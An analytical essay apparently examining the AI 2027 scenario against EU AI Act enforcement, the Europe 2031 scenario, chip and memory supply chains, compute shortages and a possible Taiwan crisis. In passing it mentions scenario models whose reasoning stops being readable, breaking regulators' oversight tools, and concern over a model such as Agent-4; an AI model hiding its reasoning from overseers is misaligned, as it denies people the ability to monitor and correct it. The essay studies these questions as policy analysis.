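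Washington is already trying to limit such independence. It leads Pax Silica, a group of about two dozen signatories, including Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, that cooperate on chips, minerals and other AI supplies. In August 2026 Reuters described a draft State Department letter warning countries that they couldn't join both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation, according to Taipei Times (2026). Brookings points out that the draft never names China and rules out any "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. That could include a coalition made up only of US allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether officials would send the letter.

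Some campaigners want a coalition of middle powers to prevent superintelligence rather than build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and a series of steps toward full agreement. The proposal doesn't depend on middle powers going first, but they could start by banning superintelligence projects at home and inviting all other countries to join. To pressure countries that refused, they would need to restrict access to chips and chipmaking equipment, tightening the restrictions as more members joined.

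But the members with the most to withhold depend heavily on American protection. South Korea and Japan have American troops on their soil. Taiwan's chip industry gives the United States a strong interest in the island's security, an effect known as the "silicon shield", which Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) expects to deepen. If Taiwan withheld its chips to make Washington slow down, it would weaken one of Washington's main reasons to defend it. A coalition without Taiwan could still withhold Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, but that would mainly slow the construction of new chip factories. This might take effect in time if superintelligence is due in 2030, as *AI 2040* assumes it would be without a deal, but not if it is due by December 2027.

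## The European Union

*AI 2027* deals with European law in a single footnote, where Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the EU lags behind because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. The AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states, therefore never affects the plot. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable models only on 2 August 2026, sixteen months after the scenario came out. Whether those rules apply to a company depends on what it sells in Europe, so the footnote explains the EU's absence well in early 2027 but less well after OpenBrain's public release in July.

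### How the AI Act reaches a foreign company

Under the EU AI Act, any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model on the EU market counts as a provider, wherever it is based, according to *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. Offering a model to Europeans through an app or a programming interface counts as supplying it, even if it is free. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

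Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. All of OpenBrain's main models would exceed the threshold.

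The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these duties. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people, could interview company staff during investigations, and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

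For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. That is roughly $60 billion a year, so the fine would equal less than four days of spending under that contract. If a company triples its turnover every year, a fine of 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's.

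Closing the market is a bigger threat than a fine. If the same developer made a quarter of its sales in Europe, losing them would cut its revenue by $5 billion a year, more than eight times the maximum fine.

### Models that never leave the company

The duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, excludes a model that its maker uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for other people and don't affect anyone's rights. A separate article exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines cover some of the cases between public sale and pure research.

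| What the company does with the model | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Offers it in the EU | Yes |
| Keeps it, but needs it to run a service for EU customers | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Trains it for later release in the EU | Some do, such as notifying the Commission |
| Offers it only outside the EU | Generally not |
| Uses it only for its own research | No |

Agent-2 and Agent-4 belong in the last row. The Commission's lawyers could argue that the full Agent-3 belongs in the second row, because OpenBrain sells Agent-3-mini from July 2027 and couldn't have made it without the larger model. OpenBrain would rely on the research exemption and would probably win, because a recital can't override an article.

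The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The code goes a little further into a company's internal affairs. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models by the time the model goes on sale, describing how the company uses that model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Signatories must also assess the risk of losing control of a model and report a theft of its weights within five days. But a model that the company never intends to offer in the EU needs no report, so OpenBrain would not have to notify the AI Office when Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

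Under SB 53, California could learn of Agent-2's abilities that spring, while the European Commission would have no clear right to ask about them.

The position changes in July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public. The narrative doesn't specify whether Europeans can use it. If they can, OpenBrain has to tell the AI Office how it made the model, and an honest answer would reveal the larger Agent-3, as British testing would. If they can't, OpenBrain gives up a market of 450 million people to avoid that disclosure. The footnote doesn't explain why the company would do that.

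### The pace of enforcement

The Commission began by requesting information in late August 2026. Such a request doesn't restrict what a developer can do, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it or gives a misleading answer.

The rest of the process is slow, though a single central enforcer helps. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* contrasts the AI Office with the 27 national authorities that enforce the EU's privacy law, some of which are understaffed. It takes the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. That law's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At the same pace, the first formal proceedings under the AI Act would begin around December 2026, and the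 first fine would come around December 2028.

The Commission has moved faster under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the biggest technology companies. It opened cases against Apple and Meta in March 2024 and decided them thirteen months later. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) took the fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, as a sign that the Commission was willing to impose real penalties. Even at that pace, a case that began with the release of Agent-3-mini in July 2027 would end in August 2028, eight months after the critical window in the race ending closes.

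Emergency orders are much quicker. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, less than two weeks after a leak of ChatGPT users' information. OpenAI blocked Italian users at once and returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to opt out of training and an age check. The order came from a national regulator under a different law, and the changes OpenAI made were small. But the case shows that a European authority can get a concession from a frontier developer in a month if the developer wants to come back.

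Washington's reaction may restrain the Commission more than procedure does. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act will produce the same conflict repeatedly because, as The Next Web noted in another article, its enforcement will fall overwhelmingly on companies from outside Europe. Think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter in July asking the AI Office to act as soon as concerns arise. But a trade war over a paperwork offence would be hard to justify to European exporters, so the Commission has a reason to save its strongest powers for a serious case, when it might have very little time to act.

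Openly published models are a further difficulty. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a very large model with public weights. The Commission could fine Moonshot, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) is a dated scenario centred on Europe. Its eight authors are AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, and Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, wrote the prose. According to the scenario's website, some of the authors had helped to shape European AI legislation or write national AI strategies for Germany and the Netherlands. Dada recalls in a post on her blog, also titled *Europe 2031*, that the others found her through her posts on X while she was planning a similar piece. Most of the work was unpaid. The Arq Foundation, which employs two of the authors, paid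 for expenses such as the website and translation. The group took no money from the AI industry, though some members have invested in European AI companies. The group thanks Kokotajlo's team for help but is not affiliated with it.

The story follows Caroline Dubois, a Commission official who sees what is coming, and her friend Christian, who runs a start-up in San Francisco. It recounts real events up to June 2026 and then speculates until March 2031. A draft divided the story at that point into two branches. In "The Drift", European leaders treat AI like any other technology, while in "The Fight" they take drastic measures in time. The draft told the first at length but included little more than an opening paragraph of the second. The published version has a single storyline, with an epilogue set in 2034 that looks back on what Europe could have done. The authors claim that this kind of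 future is plausible enough to take very seriously, but they don't call it a prediction.

| Year | What happens | What the EU does |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | American models pull further ahead | Plans to require European software for critical public services; brings an AI Act case against an American developer |
| 2027 | An open Chinese model sets off a wave of ransomware | Suffers most where agencies have already switched to European suppliers |
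| 2028 | Washington forces the Dutch to stop selling older chipmaking machines to China | Fails to unite behind the Dutch |
| 2029 | Washington rations AI by country and halves most of Europe's allocation | Votes on retaliation, without a sufficient majority |
| 2030 | American AI money buys up European carmakers and toolmakers | Begins to break apart over debt and unemployment |
| 2031 | Washington demands control of ASML | Has to choose between America, China and isolation |

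Compute explains most of the decline. *Europe 2031* gives Europe about 5% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and the United States about 80%. Its *Compute Forecast*, which borrows heavily from the AI Futures Project's work, measures capacity by the electricity it needs. The forecast has world capacity growing from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028, then falls back to slightly above 5%, although its capacity grows tenfold to almost 21 gigawatts. The American share falls to a little under 70%.

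The AI Act appears twice in the plot and changes nothing either time. The Commission's case of September 2026 is one of a series of popular announcements. In August 2028 the leading models stop reasoning in readable words, which breaks the tools that regulators rely on. Experts in Brussels want the AI Office to make developers return to readable reasoning, or at least prove that they understand their systems. This is the story's best chance for European law to affect AI safety, but the office is already in proceedings against two American developers. In the draft, it has too few staff for another case. In the Dutch edition of August 2026, Juijn and colleagues instead explain that relations with America are too strained for another one. The change matters because the Commission can hire more staff, as it did that summer, but only a change in Washington would remove the second obstacle.

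In the draft of *Europe 2031*, Washington decides in 2029 to limit most European countries and some others to a combined 15% of any provider's capacity for running its best models, at a time when Europeans use nearly a quarter. Europe can't push back because the American companies lose nothing. They already have more demand than they can serve, so they give the freed capacity to American customers or use it for their own research. The passage is about trade, but it has a clear consequence for the AI Act. The Commission's strongest penalty is to close the European market, which is a threat only to a company that needs European customers. During a severe shortage of compute, it would do almost no harm to the company.

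In the draft, the EU considers using its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows trade retaliation against a country that bullies the EU or a member state. The Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states oppose it, and Italy abstains. Approval requires a qualified majority, which is 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. These seven countries have about 28% of the population, so the motion would pass if everyone else voted for it. European disunity is a believable obstacle, but to block the motion, Spain or several smaller states would also have to withhold their support.

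The last crisis concerns ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of cutting-edge chips needs. By 2031 China is lending money to southern Europe, and Washington fears that ASML will be next to come under Beijing's influence. Under the ultimatum in the draft, a Dutch-American consortium would move ASML's most sensitive production to the United States over five years. In return, Europe would get a security guarantee, a huge amount of capital and payments to its citizens starting at perhaps €100 a year each. If the EU refused, it would lose all access to American AI. Beijing then threatens Europe's supply of rare earths and robots if the Dutch sign. The main storyline ends without a decision.

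The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* noted that the American order cutting foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 came two days after the scenario's release, about three years before the rationing in the story. The order supports the story's portrayal of Washington, but not its claim that companies can do without European customers, because Anthropic restored access worldwide as soon as it could.

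### What the critics dispute

The scenario proposes that Europe host 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, mostly by attracting American cloud companies. It also recommends a coalition of middle powers, looser labour laws, a focus on robotics and industrial AI, and a hopeful public case for the technology. Frederike Kaltheuner, a technology policy researcher who edited the book *Fake AI*, shares the frustration with European slowness but thinks these measures could leave Europe more dependent.

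She works out that 15% would mean 55 gigawatts of computing. Running all year, it would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than Germany consumed in 2024. The cloud companies could put the same scarce chips in Virginia or the Gulf, where power is cheaper, so Europe would have to offer them tax breaks, weaker environmental rules and guaranteed electricity. American states already offer similar terms for data centres. The coalition partners would be bidding for the same chips, making it harder to bargain as a group.

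The electricity figure is right, but it overstates how much extra electricity the proposal would require, because Europe is already forecast to reach almost 21 gigawatts without any change of policy. The plan would add about 34 gigawatts, or roughly 300 terawatt-hours a year, which is still a very large amount to supply within five years.

Kaltheuner then lists five premises that all have to hold. AI must spread through the economy in years rather than decades, the leading models must stay well ahead, their owners must profit, the countries that use them must profit too, and Europe must be able to win in robotics. Her best evidence concerns the second premise. By the research group Epoch AI's measure, the gap between the leading models and those behind them shrank from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. If that continues, a country cut off from the best models could use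 slightly older ones with little disadvantage. In the scenario, Washington and Beijing prevent this by banning openly published models in 2027, so much of the plot depends on that ban.

She also doubts that American guarantees of access would hold. In the story, Washington rations AI as a routine response to a shortage, and no contract would prevent that. Kaltheuner concludes that a promise is worthless if Washington will keep it only when doing so requires no sacrifice. Her argument is convincing about written promises, but the story's case depends more on the data centres, because a European government could cut the power to 15% of the world's AI compute if Washington broke its word. This would also hurt Europe, which would be left with idle chips and no American models to run on them, but the threat might still make Washington hesitate.

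Other critics question whether Europe is in a race it has to win or lose. Europe has better relations with Washington and Beijing than they have with each other, and it is a rich market for companies that need steady revenue. A country in that position often gains by staying out of both camps. On this view, ASML should be Europe's best source of leverage when two rivals both want what it makes, and it is a liability only because the scenario ranks countries by how close they are to the best AI.

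This is partly right, but American law limits how far Europe could play the two sides against each other. ASML's machines contain American technology, which lets Washington claim control over where they go. In Juijn and colleagues' scenario, the Dutch give in over the older machines in 2028 because of that rule. Juijn and colleagues concede that punishing ASML would also hurt the United States, which needs its machines, but they assume that the company can't risk finding out whether Washington is bluffing. A Dutch government with all of Europe behind it might take that risk.

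The Parliament Magazine also reports a complaint that the story ignores AI safety. *Europe 2031* replies on its website that it focuses on sovereignty because a Europe without leverage can't reduce any risk. It adds that there is a serious chance of advanced AI going badly wrong, possibly to the point of human extinction, and that it strongly supports the code of practice. But none of its five recommendations would have given the AI Office more power over the unreadable models of 2028.

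### What a developer would have to want

The EU can change the story only if a developer wants to sell in its market or needs something that Europeans control.

How much a developer needs the European market depends on demand elsewhere. Suppose European customers pay a company $5 billion a year. If the company has spare capacity, leaving Europe costs it nearly all of that revenue. If it is short of compute and customers elsewhere would pay $4.8 billion for the same capacity, leaving costs it only $200 million a year. That is a third of the maximum fine in the earlier example, so leaving would be cheaper than paying the fine. The Commission therefore has the most leverage when several developers with similar models compete for buyers, and the least when one company is far ahead and sells everything it can produce, as in *AI 2027*.

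OpenBrain never seeks European customers for Agent-2 or Agent-4, so the EU can't use market access as leverage over those models. But OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to make money and win support. In July 2027 the Commission could allow its sale in Europe only if OpenBrain gave a full account of the larger models behind it. OpenBrain might refuse. If it agreed, European governments could ask about its next model well before the October leak.

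A shortage of compute makes American developers less dependent on European buyers but more dependent on ASML, Europe's other source of power. The Dutch government, rather than the Commission, decides on export licences for ASML's machines, so the EU could use this leverage only if the Dutch agreed. The threat would also have to come early, because withholding a machine in October 2027 would not affect the chips that Agent-4 is already running on.

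## Chip makers and their suppliers

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's chips arrive on schedule. The scenario describes no decision by TSMC or any other supplier, although TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips and hawks in Beijing want to move against Taiwan because of it. In the slowdown ending, factories convert only because the treaty between Washington and Beijing requires it. Real suppliers decide years in advance how many chips the world will have, and their caution could push back the scenario's dates even if nobody intended to slow AI down.

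### The growth the scenario counts on

In *AI 2027*'s *Compute Forecast*, Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's five authors, expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. AI companies widely used the H100 in 2024. Better chips account for a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production for a factor of 1.65. The compute of OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, grows faster, by about 3.4 times a year, because its share of the world total rises from 5% to 20%.

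The factor of 1.65 depends on a guess about what suppliers would choose to do. Dean expected advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory to limit production. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix, the leading maker of this memory, expected demand to grow at the same rate. Dean thought both companies would instead double their capacity every year. He then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because the newest chips are harder to make. If the two companies had expanded capacity only 1.6-fold a year, production would have grown by only a third each year. Dean's figures for chip quality would then give about 65 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 100 million.

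Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* objects, under the heading "The missing physics", that the scenario ignores chip manufacturing, data-centre construction and energy, and that the world's chip factories would have to grow by orders of magnitude. Dean's supplement answers most of this. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% in 2027, so most of the growth could come from existing lines. The objection is right in a narrower sense, because nobody in the scenario can decide to build less.

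### Who decides how many chips there are

An AI chip passes through several companies, and each sets its own capacity.

| Step | Who decides | Time to expand | Reason to build less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | A year or more | Few customers, whose orders rise and fall together |
| Wafers and packaging | TSMC | Two to three years for a factory | A half-empty factory loses money |
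| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two to three years for a factory | Memory gluts have ruined prices before |
| Finished chips | Nvidia, within what TSMC can make | Weeks to redirect deliveries | One dominant buyer could push prices down |
| Power | Utilities, grid operators, local officials | One to several years | A power plant outlasts its customer's contract |

Chip output depends on the scarcest component. If TSMC can make processors for ten million chips but the memory makers can supply only enough memory for eight million, a bigger TSMC factory would not increase output. Each supplier therefore has a reason to build no more capacity than it expects the others to build.

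ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. It can't expand faster than its suppliers, such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. According to *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter from Capital Regime Intelligence, ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027. That is far below the 65% annual growth Dean expected for AI chips, though chip makers can also produce more AI chips by switching existing machines over from phone chips.

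It can do that only until it runs out of phone chips to displace. Europe 2031 forecasts that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI data centres from 2026 onwards. Its own forecast of world capacity would use about two-fifths of that. It expects compute growth to slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because there are too few of these machines, which helps to explain why its story includes an ultimatum over ASML. In 2025 Dean's group expected 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, but an earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast gives the group's newer figure as 300.

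### TSMC's brake

In January 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that TSMC was holding back the whole AI industry. The company's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT came out, while the big cloud companies were spending far more. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had just told investors that customers saw TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck and asked him not to worry about anything else. He also said a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC's planned spending of $52–56 billion in 2026 would therefore add almost nothing that year and only a little in 2027.

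Wei said he was "very nervous" about the sum and feared "a big disaster" if he misjudged demand. Nearly all of TSMC's costs are in its factories, so they stay the same when orders fall. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* puts the cost of a new factory at roughly $30 billion and says it loses money if it runs below 75–80% of capacity.

An example with invented numbers shows why TSMC and its customers disagree about building new factories. Suppose a factory earns TSMC $10 billion over its life if demand lasts and loses $20 billion if demand fails. TSMC should build it only if the chance that demand lasts is above 20 ÷ (10 + 20), or two-thirds. Suppose its customers would earn $40 billion from the chips if demand lasts. If they had to bear the same $20 billion loss, they would want the factory at any chance above 20 ÷ (40 + 20), or one-third. If the chance is between one-third and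 two-thirds, the customers want the factory, but TSMC is right not to build it.

Thompson describes this as TSMC moving its risk onto the cloud companies, which lose sales when chips run out. He thinks only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC build more. Customers could take back some of the risk by paying in advance, and they have the money. Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could cover three years of TSMC's capital spending, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*.

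TSMC has become less reluctant to expand since Thompson wrote. By April he thought its tone had moved from sceptical to convinced, according to a summary of his later update in Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026). In June Wei said "we are trying not to become the bottleneck", according to Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026). By October the company's capital budget for 2026 was $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That is about 50% more than it spent in 2025. JPMorgan expects TSMC to spend $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028, and says that some customers have begun to assess Intel and Samsung, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*.

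The competition Thompson wanted may already be having some effect. Wei told investors in October that he did not want to leave business to others, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). He was discussing whether TSMC could use part of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas, provided TSMC ran it. But he is still careful. He left the 2026 budget unchanged on the day he raised the sales forecast, and told investors that TSMC considers its customers' finances, data-centre construction and power supply when it judges demand, as 聯合新聞網's *台積今年資本支出不變* (2026) reports.

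Most of the new spending comes too late to help OpenBrain. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives start dates of early 2027 for one new factory in Tainan, the third quarter of 2027 for a second one in Arizona, and early 2028 for another in Tainan. Chips take months to process, package and install, so only the first factory would add much to OpenBrain's compute before the critical window closes in December 2027. Cautious decisions made from 2023 to 2025 mostly determined the supply for that year. If superintelligence is instead due in 2030, the factories TSMC is paying for now would be running in time.

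### Memory, allocation and power

High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, which would otherwise sit idle waiting for data. SK Hynix makes about 60% of it, by Dean's estimate, and Samsung and Micron make the rest. All three also use their factories to make ordinary memory for phones and computers, which leaves less capacity for high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix made a heavy loss in 2023 after the industry built too much, so its managers have a recent reason to be careful about building more.

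SK Hynix's chief executive expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. The forecast is useful evidence because it comes from someone who knows the company's orders, but it also suits a company that wants customers to sign long contracts at high prices. Outside analysts agree that memory is short. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls for stronger export controls on high-bandwidth memory because supplies are scarce. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle* claims that the newest generation of memory limits how many AI chips anyone can install, regardless of how many processors are available. If that is right, OpenBrain would get no more AI chips even if TSMC stopped holding back processor production.

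Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips and decides who gets them. Allocating chips is the one step where a supplier could change OpenBrain's compute within weeks. CNAS says American AI companies can't get enough chips, so every delivery to one buyer leaves another waiting. Nvidia has a commercial reason to spread them around, because a customer with a fifth of the world's compute could demand lower prices or design its own chips, as Dean expects the leading company to do in 2027. If Nvidia and the cloud companies that rent out its chips kept OpenBrain to 10% of the world's compute instead of 20%, OpenBrain would have half as much without any factory producing less.

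The US government could override such a choice. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues give OpenBrain's 2026 Pentagon contract a "DX" rating, the highest priority the government can attach to an order under the Defense Production Act. A contractor with a rated order passes the rating on to its suppliers, so OpenBrain could get the chips it needed for the contract from Nvidia ahead of other customers. It couldn't use the rating for the rest of its business, and the Act does not bind factories in Taiwan.

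Power is the last step. Dean expects AI data centres to need 62 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, about 50 of them in the United States. Those 50 gigawatts are less than 4% of the country's generating capacity, so Future Scouting's description of the energy problem as "insurmountable" is hard to accept. A data centre still needs a connection at a particular site, though, and local officials can refuse it. Creative Strategies claims that energy is replacing compute as the main constraint. Wei's customers told him the opposite, saying they had started work on power five or six years earlier. He then checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling equipment himself and found no shortage. Wei has an interest in believing that buyers can power his chips, but he would also lose the most if he were wrong.

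### Forecast and actual compute

The first year of Dean's forecast was close to correct. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world total from company accounts and analysts' reports, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) does the same for individual developers.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | More than 15 million |
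| Leading company, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million in the supplement, 2.5 million in the story | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's power, 2025 | 2 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | "Low double-digit" gigawatts (OpenAI's own forecast) |

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the world figure to 8 January 2026. If the total was exactly 15 million, it was 17% below Dean's forecast, or less than three months of growth at his rate. Epoch AI put it at "more than" 15 million, so the gap may be smaller. Comparing the world's power use is less helpful, because The Decoder gives over 10 gigawatts, Dean forecast 15, and *Europe 2031* starts from about 30, so the figures probably measure different things.

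The largest developers have done better than the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will increase their compute roughly fourfold in 2026, compared with 3.4-fold for the leading company in Dean's forecast. OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2025 was also slightly above the supplement's figure, though the 90% range runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A shortage therefore need not slow the leaders much while they can outbid everyone else. Chip supply also probably explains little of why progress in 2025 fell short of the scenario's pace.

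Dean was less accurate about what would run short. He thought a lack of wafers was "very unlikely" to hold back AI chips before 2028. By early 2026 Wei was calling TSMC's silicon the bottleneck, and Creative Strategies estimated that TSMC could make 20–25% fewer wafers than its customers wanted to buy. Dean expected annual growth in chip production to slow from 1.65x to about 1.25x once wafers ran short. If that limit has come early, his figures of 40 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2026 and 100 million for 2027 will be harder to reach than his 18 million was.

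### How much a shortage slows research

The authors' own account of progress gives a way to estimate the effect of a shortage. In a footnote to the March 2027 entry, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more compute. Let a be the speed of algorithmic progress and c the speed of compute growth, each equal to 1 at its normal rate. The overall pace is then

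½a + ½c

Halving compute growth sets c to ½. Compute would then take two years to grow as much as it normally does in one, so it would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). With no help from AI, the pace falls from 1 to 0.75, a loss of 25%. Once Agent-3 has made algorithmic progress four times as fast, the pace falls from 2.5 to 2.25, a loss of 10%. (The footnote rounds the 2.5 down to "roughly 2x".) With Agent-4, the loss is about 1%.

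By this reasoning, the authors can reasonably treat suppliers as background. A chip shortage matters most before AI does much of the research, and by the scenario's crisis, almost all the progress comes from algorithms. The nine months from Agent-3 to superintelligence are also too short to build a factory.

The formula assumes, however, that algorithmic progress doesn't itself need compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues contradict this in their scenario's entry for September 2027, which describes OpenBrain as "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments". Algorithmic progress is only fifty times faster despite the 300,000 copies of Agent-4, because the copies have to wait for results. Dean's supplement also keeps the share of OpenBrain's compute that runs AI researchers at about 6%, since running more of them would leave too little for their experiments.

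Experiments depend on how much compute the company has in total, so the harm from slow growth builds up. If its compute grew by a factor of 1.5 in a year instead of 2.25, OpenBrain would end the year with two-thirds of the compute it expected. The last column of the table shows the effect if algorithmic progress falls in the same proportion.

| Stage | Algorithmic speed (a) | Loss of pace if experiments need no compute | Loss of pace if experiments set the limit, after one year |
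|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 25% | 42% |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 4 | 10% | 37% |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 50 | 1% | 34% |

With Agent-4, the loss is either 1% or 34%, depending on the assumption about experiments. If the shortage had begun a year before Agent-3, getting from Agent-3 to superintelligence would take about fourteen months instead of nine, and the time between the October leak and the end of the critical window would increase from two months to three.

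The true loss probably lies between the two columns. OpenBrain can protect its experiments by taking compute from customers and training runs, and Dean already expects it to raise experiments' share from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027. Combined with the company's growth, that gives it about 22 times as much compute for experiments as in 2026. Losing a third of the total would still leave about 15 times as much. Agent-4 might also learn more from smaller experiments. But DeepCent, with half of OpenBrain's compute in August 2027, moves at half its pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit", according to the narrative. DeepCent's models are also weaker, so the comparison is imperfect, but AI 2027 evidently treats a shortage of chips as a serious problem for a rival.

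Suppliers matter more on later timelines. If growth in chip production slows to 1.25 times a year after 2027, as Dean expects, and chips keep improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, compute will grow about 1.7 times a year. The formula then gives a pace about 18% below normal for every year in which AI adds little to research. If an automated coder arrives in 2032, Lifland's median, there could be several such years.

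### A Taiwan crisis

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would not fit any of these growth curves, because it would immediately cut off most new chips. *AI 2027* comes close to this three times. Chinese officials discuss a blockade or an invasion in mid-2026, China and the United States move forces around the island in February 2027, and hawks press for action again in August, but neither a blockade nor an invasion happens and the chip supply continues.

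Thompson thinks the danger to TSMC grows with America's lead in AI. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, an earlier article he summarises in Stratechery, he argued that if AI gave the United States alone a decisive military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles alone. The scenario's Chinese leaders fear that situation by August 2027. The scenario doesn't explain why the hawks lose the argument, although fear of a war with the United States would be a good reason.

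The effect of a blockade of Taiwan on OpenBrain would depend on its date, as with an allied cut-off of chips. In Dean's forecast, the world has 40 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2027 and adds 60 million during the year, and TSMC makes about 90% of them. A blockade beginning in January would leave the world with roughly half of the compute it expected by December. One beginning in September would remove only about a quarter, and Agent-4 would already be running. American factories would be little help at first, because in January 2026 TSMC was still sending chips from Arizona back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. JPMorgan expects Intel and Samsung to stay about one generation behind TSMC, and new factories elsewhere would take at least two or three years.

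China would lose less, because by the scenario's figures slightly more than half of its new compute in the year to mid-2026 comes from chips made at home. DeepCent would keep that half while OpenBrain lost more than 80% of its new supply, so a long blockade would gradually close the gap between them. But in December 2027 OpenBrain would still have more chips and the better model. The officials who want to keep using Agent-4 would also have a stronger case, because the United States would be close to war and the model would be one of its few advantages that China could not blockade.

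## Investors, lenders and stock markets

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, nobody refuses OpenBrain funding. In the scenario, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, investors put billions into AI start-ups in July 2027, and Wall Street invests trillions in 2028. In August 2027, the White House points to a historic stock boom to calm a public that dislikes AI.

Investors and lenders could affect an AI scenario in three ways. They supply the money for chips and data centres, and can stop supplying it. They can reward or punish a company's conduct through its share price, and a company that sells shares to the public also takes on legal duties to disclose what it knows. Finally, the prices they pay, especially for long-term government bonds, imply a forecast of when AI will transform the economy.

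### Forecast and actual investment

By early 2026 in the scenario, annual spending on data centres has doubled to $400 billion and OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion. In reality, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, by the *Financial Times*' count, and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is close to the scenario's partly by luck, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out other companies' data centres. The planned increase of 77% is larger than the 65% annual growth in chip production in Dean's supplement, though some of the extra money pays for higher prices rather than more chips.

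| Measure | *AI 2027* | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending, 2025 | $400 billion | About $410 billion (all capital spending by four companies) |
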